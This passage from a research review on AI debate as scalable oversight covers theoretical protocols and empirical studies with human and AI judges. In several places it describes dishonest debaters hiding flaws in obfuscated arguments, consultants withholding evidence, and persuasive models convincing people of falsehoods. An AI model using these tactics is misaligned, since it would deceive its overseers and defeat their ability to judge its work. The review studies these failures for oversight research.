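3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims. If these imply a different probability for the claim than he gave before, and Alice predicted the direction of the change, she gains points at his expense. If she predicted the wrong direction, she loses points.
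4. Alice picks one subclaim, and they repeat steps 2 and 3 for it.
5. When they reach a claim simple enough for a person, the human judge decides it. Alice gains points if Bob's last estimate was wrong in the direction she named.

In the earlier example of 100 claims, Bob can say that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. He therefore gives every claim a 99% chance of being true but gives the conclusion no chance. Alice has to pick a claim for which his estimate is badly wrong, and she doesn't know where the error is either. She will almost certainly pick a true claim, for which Bob's 99% was only one percentage point too low. If she hides an error in the same way one level down, his estimates will be off by about one part in 10,000. Alice's reward depends on the size of Bob's mistakes, so obfuscation earns her very little.

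The danger is that Bob could say the same about 100 true claims. An honest Alice would know that each was true, but she could only show that he was one percentage point off on any of them. So the protocol protects honest provers only when their arguments are **stable**. Suppose each subclaim's truth value is wrong with probability at most ε. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion is then wrong with probability at most ρ times ε, however the errors are distributed among the subclaims. An argument that needs all 100 of its steps has a ρ of 100, because each step can have a 1% chance of being wrong while it is certain that one of them is.

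Without stability, a true argument may lose, but the protocol's guarantee against false ones still holds. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this the safer way to fail. They also think it reasonable to distrust a conclusion that depends on every one of many imprecise human judgements. Mathematical proofs are an obvious exception, since one bad line can ruin a proof. For mathematical subclaims, they suggest that debaters supply proofs that software can check. It's less clear how to handle long chains of ordinary reasoning. The honest physics arguments that Barnes and Christiano wrote out depended on many steps all being true, and debaters might lose with arguments like these even when every step was true.

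The guarantee compares Alice's average payoffs. With d rounds of splitting, an honest Alice who knows the answer to every subclaim in a stable argument can expect to earn at least 1/ρ^(d+1). If she answers correctly only 80% of the time, a suitable strategy for Bob can limit her to about 80% of that amount. The possible rewards grow by a factor of ρ each round, so a dishonest Bob loses more when Alice catches him than he could have gained earlier.

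The computation Bob needs depends on how many subclaims he faces at once. With q subclaims, it includes a factor of 2^(3q), because he has to give a probability for every combination of true and false. For 100 subclaims, this factor is about 10^90. The theory therefore assumes that Alice divides each claim into a small, fixed number of parts, so she would have to organise a 100-step argument as a tree.

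The result also relies on a weaker kind of equilibrium than one might hope for, a **Stackelberg equilibrium**, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other plays the best reply to it. Here Alice commits first, and the proof constructs a Bob whose estimates she can't tell from the truth on average. He may do badly against a different Alice. Nobody could build him the way the proof describes, because that would require knowing the true answers. The proof shows only that a fairly efficient Bob exists, so developers would have to hope that training finds him. To make this more likely, Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for every update to Alice.

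The guarantee holds on average over many questions, so it doesn't ensure the right verdict in any particular debate. The main theorem also had to be corrected, because an earlier preprint contained an error in the definition of stability. Chen, Li and Xun found and fixed the error, then joined the original authors for the revised version of July 2026.

### How many mistakes would it take?

Li and colleagues designed a simpler protocol that covers the same stable arguments and has a stronger guarantee. Bob only has to work out how many of Alice's subclaims would have to be false for her conclusion to be false. He no longer has to estimate probabilities.

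Li and colleagues give the example of a social science claim that we should accept if most of the published studies are sound and support it. Suppose there are 99 studies, and Alice says that 66 of them meet that standard. If most of the studies don't meet it, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of her 66 reports must be false. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a 17 in 66 chance of picking a false report, which they round to 1/4. Ten independent checks, each with a 1/4 chance of finding a false report, would all miss only about 6% of the time. Bob doesn't need to know beforehand which studies are suspect.

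Suppose instead that Alice says 50 of the 99 studies support the claim. One false report is enough to reverse the majority, and checking one of the 50 at random has only a 2% chance of finding it. To be certain, Bob would have to check all 50. Under the protocol he doesn't have to, because he can object that Alice's argument depends too much on single studies, and she then loses.

The general measure is **fractional block sensitivity**, written ρ. Each subclaim gets a weight of zero or more, chosen so that any set of mistakes that would reverse the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The smallest possible total for all the subclaims is ρ. In the example of the 66 studies, it takes 17 mistakes to reverse the conclusion, so each study gets a weight of 1/17 and ρ is about 3.9. The definition of stability uses the same ρ. If Bob picks subclaims in proportion to their weights, he has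 at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false one whenever the conclusion is false.

| Alice's argument | False reports needed to get a wrong conclusion | Chance that one random check finds one | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 99 of 99 studies support the claim | 50 | 51% | 2.0 |
| 66 of 99 support it | 17 | 26% | 3.9 |
| 55 of 99 support it | 6 | 11% | 9.2 |
| 50 of 99 support it | 1 | 2% | 50 |
| The conclusion needs all of 100 steps | 1 | 1% | 100 |

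The full protocol has four steps:

1. Alice answers the question, divides the claim into subclaims, and says which are true. Her answers must imply her conclusion by a rule that everybody accepted at the start, such as a majority vote.
2. Bob calculates the sensitivity of her argument. If it is above an agreed limit ρ, Alice loses.
3. Otherwise Bob picks a subclaim at random, using the weights, and Alice has to defend her answer to it in the same way.
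4. After d levels, a human judge decides the last subclaim. Alice wins if her answer matches the judge's.

An honest Alice always wins if she can find arguments within the limit and answer all their subclaims. If her original answer is wrong, Bob has at least a 1/ρ chance of following an error down at each level, so he catches her in a single run with probability at least 1/ρ^d. Catching her reliably takes on the order of ρ^d runs, or ρ^d log n if the chance of missing her must become very small as questions get longer.

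With a ρ of 4 and three levels, Bob catches a false answer at least once in 64 runs on average, and about 150 runs give him a 90% chance of catching it. If every claim is divided into 99 parts, there are 970,299 claims at the bottom level, so the protocol saves Bob many runs. But if each conclusion needs all 99 of its parts, ρ is 99 and the protocol saves him none. The protocol deals with obfuscated arguments by making Alice lose when she uses an argument in which a single mistake could be decisive. It doesn't find the hidden mistake in such an argument any faster than a random search would.

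Honesty is a **dominant strategy** for both debaters here, meaning it is the best choice whatever the other side does. In prover-estimator debate, Bob might need a different strategy for each Alice, but here the same weighted choice works against all of them. The guarantee also holds for each question rather than only on average. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable, which seems plausible, but their paper contains no experiments.

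They also proved that no other protocol could do much better under the same conditions. If every split in an argument has a sensitivity of at least ρ, and all the final questions to the human judge are different, then any method that gives the right verdict with probability 1 − ε must consult human judgement at least (1 − 2ε)ρ^d times. For 90% reliability with ρ = 4 and three levels (d = 3), that is at least 52 consultations. The limit applies even if an honest Bob helps the judge and both can see the entire argument. Bob can't avoid it by predicting what a person would say, because those predictions count as consultations too.

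This lower bound assumes **black-box access to human judgement**. A protocol can put questions to a person and use the answers, but it can't use any knowledge of how the person reaches them. Some of the most powerful methods in complexity theory need that knowledge. For example, the PCP ("probabilistically checkable proofs") theorem makes it possible to rewrite a proof so that reading just three randomly chosen bits is a meaningful check. This would be an excellent way to catch one mistake in 100 steps, but the rewriting requires the exact program that decides whether a step is valid. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* points out that the theorem is false when that program relies on a black box.

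Using such methods for debate would more or less require reading the code that implements human judgement, which Li and colleagues think is implausible. They leave open whether a weaker assumption about how people judge would help. Another possibility is to exploit the fact that Bob can solve the same problems as Alice and that Alice has limits too. Li and colleagues also discuss July 2026 work by Chen, Kalai and Xi, which uses a single prover without an opponent. That approach requires either a computation that tolerates some wrong judgements or a mathematical structure in the judgements.

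### An attempt to train the players

All these guarantees are about which strategies exist, not whether models would learn them. In *When Debate Fails*, a paper from a symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train language models in prover-estimator debate. They used Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, which are very small by current standards. The models debated questions from QuALITY, a multiple-choice dataset about passages that are often several thousand words long. The prover claimed that an answer was correct and divided this claim into subclaims, and the estimator gave each subclaim a probability.

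Guan and Hou used larger models, GPT-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, in place of the human judge. They trained the estimator directly on these models' verdicts, penalising it by the squared difference between its probability and the verdict. They trained the prover by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for exposing the estimator's errors and reaching correct answers. They updated the estimator five times for each prover update, following the theoretical recommendation that the follower, here the estimator, should learn faster.

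Neither player improved much. With the smallest model, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and its errors fluctuated without a lasting trend. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its behaviour hardly differed from the untrained model's. The larger models were not consistently better. In a sample debate with the 3-billion-parameter model, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator's probabilities stayed close to 50% even though it could read the passage.

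The theory assumes an estimator with accurate probabilities, stable arguments, players who find good replies to each other, and a reliable final judge. Guan and Hou report that all four assumptions failed. They blame a structural mismatch between the game's incentives and how language models learn, and say scale alone doesn't explain the failure. The experiment can't really establish this, because a prover that can't yet divide a claim into relevant parts hasn't reached the stage where the incentives could work or fail. Training was also short. The smallest model trained for around 100 rounds, and the largest took four days to complete 120.

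Guan and Hou acknowledge that their models were small and their debates shallow, and they don't regard their result as a refutation of prover-estimator debate. They didn't test arguments with deliberately hidden flaws, so the experiment doesn't show whether a competent estimator could resist the obfuscated arguments that the protocol was meant to handle. They suggest getting reliable verdicts, coherent subclaims and an accurate estimator before testing the players on hidden flaws.

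## Does debate help people judge correctly?

The theory describes judges who never err on the final question, so it doesn't show whether real people reach better verdicts after hearing two sides. Researchers at New York University began testing this in 2022 and at first found no benefit. Results improved once they stopped letting the judge read the source material, but that change makes it harder to tell how much the arguing helps. The studies of human judges all used assigned debate, so a judge who guesses is right half the time.

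### When the judge can read the story

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired 14 experienced writers to argue about questions from QuALITY, the dataset that Guan and Hou later used. Most of the passages were science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. For each question, one writer argued for the right answer and another for a tempting wrong one, each in at most 500 characters. Each writer also picked one to three snippets from the passage as evidence, and earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer.

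The judges were 194 online workers who had 90 seconds per question and could look through the whole story. With the story alone, they chose the right answer 62.5% to 70.2% of the time, depending on how the researchers had picked the wrong answer. Adding quoted snippets raised this to between 72.3% and 74.0%. When judges saw the arguments as well, accuracy was between 67.7% and 71.7%. The snippets helped, but the arguments added nothing and may have done slight harm. In a follow-up survey of 91 judges, 21 said they had ignored the arguments, some after finding the arguments too misleading.

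The two writers had worked separately, so neither had answered the other. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) tested whether rebuttals would help by paying writers to attack the earlier arguments. They also chose better judges, the 16 most accurate of 32 people in a pilot, and gave them up to five minutes for each judgement, with the option to abstain. With the story and snippets, judges were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5%. With arguments and rebuttals added, they were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. A larger penalty for wrong answers made judges abstain more often, but the arguments still made no difference.

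Poorly written arguments don't explain this result, because two people rated a sample of them for quality and the average was above 7 out of 10. But these were limited tests of debate. The writers wrote all the arguments in advance, the judge couldn't ask questions, and a judge who can look up a passage has less need for an advocate to describe it.

### Hiding the story

Michael and colleagues used the same dataset but didn't let the judge see the story. Nineteen people, including 12 members of the university's debate team and six of the researchers, took turns as debaters and judges. A debater could write 750 characters per turn, up to 250 of them quoted from the story, and the software highlighted real quotations so the judge could trust them. The judge could comment after each round and decided when to stop. On average, the judge had seen 3.5% of the story by then.

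Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. If the two formats worked equally well, a gap at least this large would arise about 4% of the time (p = 0.04). Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4.0 for consultancies.

An opponent seems to have helped because it could quote evidence that a dishonest consultant would withhold. Dishonest consultants fooled the judge 40% of the time, and in 52% of failed consultancies, the judge never got the dishonest consultant to reveal the evidence that would have settled the question. In 46% of failed debates, the honest debater had overlooked useful evidence, and in 25%, the judge had stopped after one round, before anyone could answer a lie. Each format had only about two dozen failures, so these breakdowns are rough.

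The 10-point gap is also less certain than it looks. The p-value was calculated as if all verdicts were independent, but the same few people judged many times, and some debates shared a story or a question. Debates began in February 2023 and consultancies didn't begin until June, so the mix of participants differed. Michael and colleagues checked for such differences but could only partly control for them.

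The judges' stated confidence was less impressive than their accuracy. They gave a probability for each answer, which was scored using a logarithmic rule with a small penalty for each extra round. The best possible score was 0, and a judge who said 50% at the start and stopped would have scored −1. The average was −0.89 for debates and −1.24 for consultancies. Confident mistakes lower the score heavily under this rule, and judges made enough of them to lose most of what they gained by being right more often.

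Michael and colleagues also tried GPT-4 as the debater, with people still judging. Accuracy was 78% in 87 debates and 80% in 76 consultancies, so the opponent made no measurable difference. GPT-4 was bad at lying, and an opponent can't add much when judges usually catch the lie without one. Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer, and 74% of the time when it defended the right one.

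### More persuasive debaters

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got better results from model debaters. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a second model picked the one most likely to persuade a judge (best-of-N sampling with N = 16). The judge again couldn't see the story, and a program marked whether each quotation came from it. Transcripts in both formats had the same 900-word limit, so any advantage for debate couldn't come from giving the judge more to read.

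| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

The human results come from 21 trained judges, chosen from 30, who made 953 judgements in the test phase. Debate's advantage over consultancy was clear when judges only read a finished transcript (p = 0.001) and borderline when they could take part (p = 0.048). Letting judges ask questions didn't make debate more accurate, which surprised Khan and colleagues. When judges only read the debates, they were at least 75% confident on 65% of the questions, and 94% of those verdicts were right.

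They also tested whether better persuaders are more dangerous. In a tournament among 20 debaters built from four language models, each debater won more often when it argued for the right answer, and this advantage was larger for the more persuasive debaters. An AI judge was therefore more accurate when it heard stronger debaters. But selecting consultants for persuasiveness helped them most when they defended wrong answers, and the judge's accuracy fell.

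This is some of the best evidence for Irving and colleagues' claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. However, the trend comes from AI judges, and choosing the best of 16 drafts optimizes a debater much less than long training would. Khan and colleagues add that RLHF had already made their models tend towards honesty, so a model that set out to deceive might behave differently.

A lone persuader seems able to mislead people too. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), language models convinced unsure people of falsehoods as easily as of truths. Arguing for a falsehood worked less well only on people already confident of the truth. True claims also had a smaller advantage when a model argued for them than when a person did. The researchers suggest that this advantage may shrink further as AI systems become more persuasive. A second debater should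 help with this problem.

### How much the hidden text explains

A judge who knows nothing about a story will learn something from almost any real quotation. In the study by Khan and colleagues, people judged correctly 60% of the time with no help, 78% with a single consultant who was on the wrong side half the time, and 88% with debate. Roughly two thirds of the 28-point gain therefore came without an opponent, and the opponent added the other 10 points. In the earlier experiment, judges were also 10 points more accurate with human debaters than with human consultants.

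Even those 10 points may not come from argument. A consultant quotes passages that support one side, while two debaters quote passages for each side. The judge might have done as well with both sets of quotations and no commentary. The experiments by Parrish and colleagues come closest to testing this, and their judges did at least as well with quotations alone as with quotations and arguments. But those judges could also read the story, so the result may not hold for judges who can't.

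Besides hiding the text, the later, successful studies differed from the unsuccessful ones by letting debaters respond to each other over several rounds and giving human judges more time. In the GPT-4 sessions, debate didn't beat consultancy even though the text was hidden. Hiding the text mainly explains why judges do so much better than guessing.

A future AI system's advantage over its judge may be better reasoning, or knowledge from training that it can't easily cite, rather than a document it can quote. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without verified quotations, a dishonest debater could have invented another version of the story without the judge being able to tell. Kenton and colleagues found in 2024 that on tasks with no text hidden from the judge, debate did not consistently beat an AI judge answering alone.

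### Judges who already have an opinion

People often have views on questions that matter, unlike questions about an obscure science fiction story. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested debate on 121 claims about COVID-19, such as whether homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical ones. They screened 650 people in the United States and chose 34 who broadly accepted the scientific consensus and 34 who were sceptical of it. GPT-4o acted as debater and consultant and could cite scientific sources.

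Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after consultancy, with 448 sessions of each. Final accuracy was therefore 10.1 points higher with debate (p < 0.01). The difference was 15.2 points for people with mainstream views and 4.7 points for sceptics, and the sceptics' result could be due to chance (p = 0.2).

Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points both for people who trust the scientific consensus and for sceptics. Consultancy raised sceptics' accuracy by 5 points but lowered the other group's by 7.5. This difference between the groups is uncertain, because a statistical test of whether the format's effect depended on people's prior views gave a p-value of 0.13.

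Consultancy did badly because people tended to follow the consultant. They switched to the right answer 74.7% of the time when the consultant rightly disagreed with them, but kept their correct answer only 49.3% of the time when the consultant was wrong. People with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of consultancies, compared with 8.6% of debates.

Debate also made people's confidence more realistic than consultancy did. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between stated confidence and what turned out to be true, so lower is better. People scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Someone who had no idea and always said 50% would score 0.25, which is only slightly worse than people did after debate and better than they did after consultancy.

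The 896 sessions came from only 68 people, so they carry less information than 896 independent sessions would. GPT-4o also helped choose the claims, which were then checked manually. COVID-19 is a useful subject because fact-checked claims exist and people disagree about them, but most participants had presumably heard many of the arguments before.

### Correcting false beliefs

Carro and colleagues instead looked for subjects people might be wrong about without caring much. They chose ten scientific and technical developments, including supersonic airliners, images of black holes and mirror-image molecules, and wrote ten pairs of statements about each. In one pair, about American policy in the 1970s, the true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights and so held back an existing market. The false one is that it funded exploratory research and then lost interest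 because the idea wasn't viable.

Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides in three turns of up to 100 words each. Participants had to agree not to look anything up. In the debate about supersonic flight, the honest side pointed out that Concorde entered commercial service in 1976. The other side replied that you can't ban something that doesn't functionally exist.

Each person judged one debate or consultancy. Carro and colleagues count 507 human participants across five experiments, though the groups in their results add up to 493:

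| What people did | People | Right before | Right at the end | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 |
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| Debate, then a question on a related point | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% | 1.0 |
| Debate, then discussion with other people | 127 | 52.0% | 62.2% | 0.37 |
| Debate, then discussion with two AI models | 105 | 50.5% | 57.1% | 1.0 |

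The p-values include a correction for the number of tests, because a researcher who runs many tests will find some striking results by luck.

Of the 92 people behind the main result, 54 were wrong before the debate, and 19 of those (35%) switched to the right answer. Of the 38 who were right, only 4 (11%) switched away from it. After consultancy, 41% of the people who had been wrong switched and so did 44% of those who had been right, as we'd expect if the consultant's arguments were equally persuasive for right and wrong answers. People's average confidence also rose from 57% to 73%, while their accuracy fell slightly.

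This is good evidence that debate made people's judgments more accurate, but it doesn't show that those judgments became reliable. The p-value of 0.028 is for the increase from 41.3% to 57.6%, not for whether 57.6% is better than guessing. With 92 people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 47% to 67%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing. Among people who started with a false general belief about the topic, accuracy rose from 20.0% to 44.4%, so most were still wrong after the debate. A training signal with this many errors would often reward the wrong debater.

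The debate group's low starting point also makes debate look slightly better than it should. The consultancy group began 10 points higher, so it had fewer mistakes to correct. The final accuracies of 57.6% and 48.8% are close enough that the gap could be chance, so the difference in how people switched answers is more convincing evidence.

Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit of debate carries over to related questions, such as whether a crash in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. In their experiment, final accuracy on these questions was 58.4%, which was not significantly above chance. This was similar to accuracy on the questions people had heard debated, but the uncertainty was about 14 percentage points in either direction, so a real difference could easily have gone unnoticed.

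For all ten topics, the true general position is that scientists or engineers have achieved something or are making progress, and the false one is that they haven't. Someone who left a debate more inclined to believe in technical progress would therefore have scored better, even if they hadn't followed the arguments. Including topics on which the sceptical side was right would have tested this. Carro and colleagues wrote the statements from sources such as NASA's own materials, but no subject experts checked them.

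Confidence predicted accuracy less well than in the hidden-story debates. When Carro and colleagues pooled the people who had judged alone with those who went on to a human discussion, verdicts given with at least 75% confidence were right 74% of the time. Khan and colleagues had found 94% accuracy at the same threshold.

### AI judges on the same statements

Carro and colleagues also showed the debates to eight AI models, asking each for its answer before and after:

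| Judge | Before | After | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 0.068 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.4% | 62.8% | 0.17 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | < 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.2% | 58.6% | 0.48 |

After debate, GPT-5.2 became more accurate, and Claude Sonnet 4 became less accurate by an amount that could be chance. Consultancy significantly lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy, from 84.4% to 76.6%. The five larger models were far more accurate than people both before and after the debate, although readers could take the paper's title, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, to mean that people were the better judges. These models probably knew most of the facts from training, so there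 was little for a debate to correct.

The three small models had the simpler problem of favouring whichever argument came first. Llama was right 83.3% of the time when the true side opened and 42.4% when the false side did, and Gemma was right 67.7% and 27.3% of the time. Most of their decline in accuracy came from debates that the false side opened, so it reflects how these models read a transcript more than the quality of the arguments.

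To give the models something to correct, Carro and colleagues instructed some of them to hold a false general belief. Claude Sonnet 4 then fell from 13.1% to 8.1% after debate, while Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. It's unclear what this measures, because the instructions told a model to answer from its assigned point of view but also to change its mind if it heard strong enough reasons. One model may just have stayed in character better than another.

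Rahman and colleagues had tried something similar with more success. They used GPT-4o as the judge and gave it personas based on their human participants' age, politics, COVID-19 beliefs and other characteristics. When the debaters also knew these details, the judge was 78.5% accurate after debate, compared with 69.8% for GPT-4o without a persona and 70.1% for the people themselves. The debaters were also GPT-4o, so the judge was no weaker than they were.

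Khan and colleagues found that AI judges' accuracy rose from 48% to 76%, but those judges couldn't have known the answers without the hidden story. Carro and colleagues think this explains the contrast. In their view, debate helps most when it supplies missing information and less when it has to change a belief. Their own human judges are a partial exception, since many had the wrong belief and changed it. But they held these beliefs loosely, with average confidence of 58%, and some may well not have known about Concorde.

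### Three judges instead of one

Some theorists hope that juries would make judge hacking harder, because an argument that exploits one person's bias may not work on someone else. Carro and colleagues tested this by grouping 216 human verdicts into 72 three-person juries whose members had seen the same debate. A majority vote was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting votes by confidence raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%. Both improvements had a p-value of 0.028.

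The 72 panels never met. The researchers formed them afterwards from people who had judged alone or given a verdict before a discussion, so the result isn't independent evidence that debate works. Majority voting alone would also produce much of the advantage over a single judge. If three people are each right 57.6% of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority will be right about 61% of the time. Panels help less when members share a mistake. Where most members had started with the false general belief, even the weighted vote was right only 44.4% of the time after the debate.

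Discussion didn't make the human groups more accurate. Their accuracy was 63.0% after the debate and 62.2% after three to ten minutes of discussion, while their average confidence rose from 66% to 71%. Among people who discussed the debate with two AI models, accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could be chance.

Discussion could make AI judges less accurate. Carro and colleagues formed panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, giving some copies a true general belief and others a false one. When the copies had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49.0% after the debate to 44.0% after the discussion (p = 0.022). Copies in the minority changed their answers 53.8% of the time, compared with 5.1% for copies in the majority. When consensus wasn't required, copies in the minority switched 25.1% of the time and accuracy barely changed.

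Mixed panels of seven judges drawn from five models, each judge with its own persona, improved from 58.3% to 64.3% through discussion (p = 0.006), whereas panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 did not improve. Because the mixed panels varied in both model and persona, the experiment can't show which kind of variety helped.

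## Does debate help a weaker AI judge a stronger one?

Training a model through debate requires a verdict on every practice debate, and people can't supply nearly that many. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues made about 5 million calls to language models to test debate on nine sets of 128 questions, without training any model. Carro and colleagues collected more than 75,000 judgments from AI models, over a hundred times as many as they collected from people. An AI judge will therefore have to give most of the verdicts in training. The judge would probably be weaker than the model being trained, because developers will want a judge they already trust.

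In experiments, the judge is usually a smaller or older model than the debaters. Researchers can also create a gap by hiding a text from the judge, as Khan and colleagues did, or by letting the debaters reason privately before they speak while the judge has to answer at once. The gap varies widely. When Elasky and colleagues tested each of their models alone, the debater in one pair solved 62.5% of a set of logic puzzles and the judge solved 12.5%. In another pair, the debater solved 73.7% of a set of programming problems and the judge solved 65.2%.

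Judges and debaters also tend to be similar kinds of model. Kenton and colleagues, who trained a model through debate in 2026, warn that their judge and debaters had similar designs and training data. People overseeing superhuman AI might make different mistakes from those a model judge makes.

### Nine tasks, with and without a hidden text

The 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues was the first broad test beyond QuALITY. They kept that dataset and added two more reading tasks with a hidden article. They also used five tasks with no hidden text, covering mathematics, logic, graduate-level science, general knowledge and common misconceptions, and one task with images that everyone could see. Each question came with the right answer and a randomly chosen wrong one.

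Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 argued both sides for three rounds. It wrote four versions of each speech and picked the most persuasive. The judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Gemini Pro 1.5 itself.

Judges were more accurate after debate than after consultancy on every kind of task. But consultancy is a weak baseline, so the more useful comparison is with the judge answering alone:

| Judge | Debate compared with answering alone, article hidden | The same comparison, nothing hidden |
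|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No clear difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Better | Worse |

Gemma 7B was probably too weak to learn much from a debate. Gemini Pro 1.5 was as strong as the debaters, so it had little to learn from them when no information was hidden from the judge. The relevant cases are therefore GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0, and Kenton and colleagues interpret those results as showing a small benefit or none. One p-value of 0.037 among four judges is weak evidence. On the image task, which only Gemini Pro 1.5 could judge, debate again made no clear difference (p = 0.11).

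Debate helped when the judge couldn't read the article, but every judge, including Gemma 7B, did best when it could. The debaters passed on only part of the information the judge needed.

Kenton and colleagues also varied the format. Cutting the debate from three rounds to one made no significant difference, and neither did showing the judge six worked examples. Asking the judge to reason step by step either lowered accuracy or left it about the same. They suspect that a weak judge then relies on its own poor reasoning and ignores the debaters' better reasoning. Picking the best of four speeches made debaters more persuasive without making the judge significantly more accurate, which is a mildly bad sign if the selection is meant to imitate training. Stronger debaters did raise the judge's accuracy somewhat, mainly when only the debaters could see the text in question, but the effect was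 smaller and less consistent than Khan and colleagues had found.

The judges may have lacked practice at reading debates critically, since developers mostly train and test language models on answering questions directly. Kenton and colleagues suggested training judges on debates, but didn't try it.

The judge's general ability seems to matter a good deal. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) describes a similar experiment on TruthfulQA, the dataset of common misconceptions, with models of many capability levels. The judge's success rose with its general capability, while the debaters' success stayed flat, as expected if two opponents cancel each other out. The paper treats this as promising, because a capable judge might cope with very persuasive debaters. However, the experiment assumes that the debaters actually argue against each other.

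### When both debaters are wrong

In real training nobody can assign the right answer to one side, so models will have to propose their own answers, and sometimes every answer will be wrong. Kenton and colleagues also tried letting one debater choose its side, but made the other argue the opposing side.

Elasky and Nakasako let every debater choose its own answer, and in February 2026 they reported mostly negative results. The debaters wrote programs or solved visual puzzles, and a weaker model from the same family judged whether the solutions were right. GPT-5-nano judged GPT-5-mini, and Qwen3-4B judged Qwen3-8B. Debate led to worse verdicts than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions, equally good ones in four and better ones in one. In nearly every condition, the judge did at least as well when it saw the solutions without any arguments.

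The worst results came from programming debates in which two GPT-5-mini debaters each proposed a program. The judge could approve both, one or neither. It approved 30% of wrong programs when it saw only the code, 39% after each debater separately defended its program, and 90% after a debate. When both programs were wrong, the judge's verdicts were right 62% of the time after the separate defences and 11% after a debate. Elasky and Nakasako think the judge saw two confident debaters answering each other's objections and concluded that one of them had to be right.

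Some of these mistakes may not have been the judge's. The programming tasks came from BigCodeBench, a dataset of 1,140 tasks with tests that check each program. One task asks for a series of dates that includes both the start and end dates. From 1 to 10 January there are ten dates, but the test accepted only nine. Both debaters wrote programs that gave ten, and the judge approved them, but they failed the test, so the judge appeared to have made a mistake. Another test required three files in one folder to have the same name, which is impossible.

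Elasky and Nakasako found 171 tasks with broken tests and 208 with ambiguous instructions. Repairing the dataset raised judge accuracy by 20 to 25 percentage points, a bigger change than most debate experiments have reported from debate itself. By May, a fuller review, done mainly with language models, had flagged 646 of the 1,140 tasks. Elasky and colleagues then attributed the 90% figure to faulty tests and instructions, although the figure in the February post was for a version of the dataset they had already partly cleaned. Credulous judges and bad tests may both have contributed to it.

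### A critic who is free to agree

For their main study in May 2026, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky and colleagues dropped BigCodeBench. They used 976 problems from programming competitions and the 120 puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver works out a rule from example grids and applies it to a new grid. The judge could see the whole problem and the proposed solution. The debate had four steps:

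1. The proposer writes a solution.
2. The critic reads it, decides whether to agree and gives reasons.
3. Both make two more speeches, each without seeing what the other is about to say.
4. The judge decides whether the solution is correct.

Suppose the proposer's program is meant to find the largest number in a list, but it starts from zero, so it fails when every number is negative. The critic can give the list −3, −1, −7. A judge who would never have thought of that case can still trace the program and see that it returns 0 instead of −1.

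The researchers compared the full debate with three versions that left parts out. In the first, the judge saw only the solution. In the second, open consultancy, the proposer also defended the solution, but there was no critic. In the third, the judge saw the solution and the critic's opening, but not the later speeches.

They scored judges by **macro-F1**, which runs from 0 to 1. For the verdict "correct", the F1 score combines the share of approved solutions that were right with the share of right solutions that the judge approved. Macro-F1 averages this with the same score for the verdict "incorrect", so it penalises judges who approve everything. If 60.8% of solutions are right, a judge who always says "correct" is 60.8% accurate but has a macro-F1 of only 0.378.

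In June, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, added three sets of hard mathematics problems. These are the judges' macro-F1 scores:

| Task | Debater and judge | Solution only | Consultancy | Solution and critic's opening | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
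| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
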